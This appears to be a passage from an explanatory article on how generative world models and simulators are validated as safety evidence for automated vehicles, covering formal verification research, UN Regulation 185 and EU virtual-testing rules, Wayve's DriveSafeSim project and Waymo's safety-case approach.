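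A model that draws one image per state also ignores changes in light and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds some of that variation. Its model takes a few extra numbers that represent physical conditions such as lighting, each within a stated range, and the proof must hold for every value in those ranges.

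They tested the method on emergency braking for an obstacle up to 60 metres away, at speeds up to 30 metres per second, and divided this range of starting conditions into 10,000 cells. With colour images, the method proved 4,677 cells safe, found a crash in 3,498 and left the other 1,825 undecided after 550 hours of processor time. The crashes are weak evidence against the controller, because full braking slows this car by 7.9 metres per second squared, and no controller could stop it in time from about 32 percent of the starting conditions.

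The method is far from handling a system like GAIA-2. Akinwande and colleagues' colour model has 29,000 parameters, and GAIA-2 has 8.4 billion. The colour model's images are 32 × 32 pixels, an area that GAIA-2 compresses into a single cell. They trained the model on images from the CARLA simulator, and no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. A proof can replace thousands of sampled rollouts, but engineers still have to validate the world model it applies to.

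### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Regulators already accept simulation as part of the evidence for an automated vehicle if the manufacturer can justify trusting the simulator. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles divide that justification into five parts: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. Of these, only the soundness of the algorithms is much harder to show for a learned simulator than for a conventional one. The UN regulation on driver assistance also has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

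The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), although Autonomous Vehicle International reported a wait of only about a month. UN Regulation 185 sets common requirements for approving vehicles. Countries can incorporate a companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, into their own law.

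The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the companion text's requirements for manufacturers: a safety management system, a combination of virtual, track and road tests, a documented safety case, and monitoring after release. Virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft relied on this kind of assurance process rather than explicit performance figures.

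Two documents from the final months of drafting contain an idea close to the Munich group's envelope. A proposal of 10 June, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In an explanatory note, also listed there, the European Commission expects any virtual tests an assessor uses to check a manufacturer's claims to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Neither GlobalAutoRegs summary mentions software that detects when a test has left that scope, so the manufacturer and the assessor may have to detect this themselves.

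These UN summaries cover virtual testing in general and set no separate conditions for generative simulators. The EU's rules appeared a year before GAIA-1. A 2024 white paper from the engineering association IEEE mentions world models as an emerging simulation technology, but according to Oefinger and colleagues it sets no criteria for accepting their results. A manufacturer that wants to rely on generated tests must therefore meet general credibility requirements, and an assessor must judge how those requirements apply to a video model.

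Regulators are also considering letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. Most participants at a UN workshop in May 2026 wanted to build on the automated-driving text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*. They had not yet agreed on levels of credibility, safety margins, or how to treat uncertainty, and these are the points on which a generative simulator would be hardest to approve.

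Britain and the European Commission have made a joint proposal on virtual testing, based on Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets the standard at least as high as the safety of a careful and competent human driver, but that standard does not specify how a company may demonstrate it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so they can sell a car without federal accreditation of their simulator. The company therefore makes the first judgement about how far to trust its simulated tests. NHTSA can order or oversee a remedy once a defect emerges, as it did after the San Antonio flood.

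### Validating GAIA-3

In DriveSafeSim, a government-funded British project, Wayve and the University of Warwick's Warwick Manufacturing Group are studying whether generative simulators such as GAIA-3 can support formal safety evaluation. Zenzic, which promotes automated transport in Britain, says the partners will develop a "Fidelity Assurance Framework" to assess a simulator across driving conditions and kinds of behaviour. The framework could supply much of the evidence that L2 requires. Public descriptions of the project give its aims but no results.

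The two partners have published a related framework for assessing the datasets used for self-driving cars, announced in the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). Good coverage in a dataset makes a reliable simulator more likely, but it doesn't show that the simulated car brakes correctly.

Wayve's part in the project gives the researchers access to a commercial simulator and its training data, but it also means that Wayve is helping to design the test of its own product. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever sets the test conditions should be independent, as well as whoever runs the test. They point out that a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle may have to rely on the vendor's simulator, because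 only the vendor knows the details of its sensors and past failures. The agency then can't tell a robust vehicle from one that does well only in conditions the vendor chose.

The Stanford brief concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use. The evidence on action-following, physics and transfer supports this. Benchmarks can show that one model follows commands better than another, but a regulator needs to know how often a particular simulator misses a particular kind of crash. The brief recommends that the American standards institute NIST develop shared methods, and that regulators keep requiring rigorous field tests until those methods mature. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs a company that sells world models, so this view is not limited to the industry's critics.

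### Simulation in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. For example, road records of how often pedestrians step out from between parked vans, track tests with a dummy, and simulated rollouts might together support the claim that a car rarely hits such pedestrians. However many rollouts there are, they add nothing to the argument unless someone can also support the claim that the simulator's results are reliable for this manoeuvre at these speeds.

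Waymo set out its approach in the 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The company's overall claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. To support that claim, it considers hazards in the vehicle's design, in how the vehicle drives, and in running the service, such as a car stranding its passengers. Waymo also assesses how credible the case's reasoning and evidence are.

Simulation contributes mainly to the claims about driving. In one kind of test, a collision is imminent, and Waymo compares its software's response with that of a modeled human driver who is unimpaired and never looks away from the danger. In another, Waymo runs new software through large numbers of simulated drives to estimate how it would perform in service. Waymo considers these results alongside track tests, road driving and hazard analyses, and a release doesn't depend on any one of them.

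Waymo published this approach before it announced its World Model, so outsiders can't tell from it how much passing a generated test could add to the company's safety case. To use a generated test on a flooded 40 mph road as evidence, Waymo would need to measure how the real car detects water and brakes on a wet surface, then compare those measurements with the generated version. Without them, Waymo could still argue that its cars are safe because they avoid such roads in heavy rain, but that argument would rest on weather forecasts and maps rather than on the generated test.
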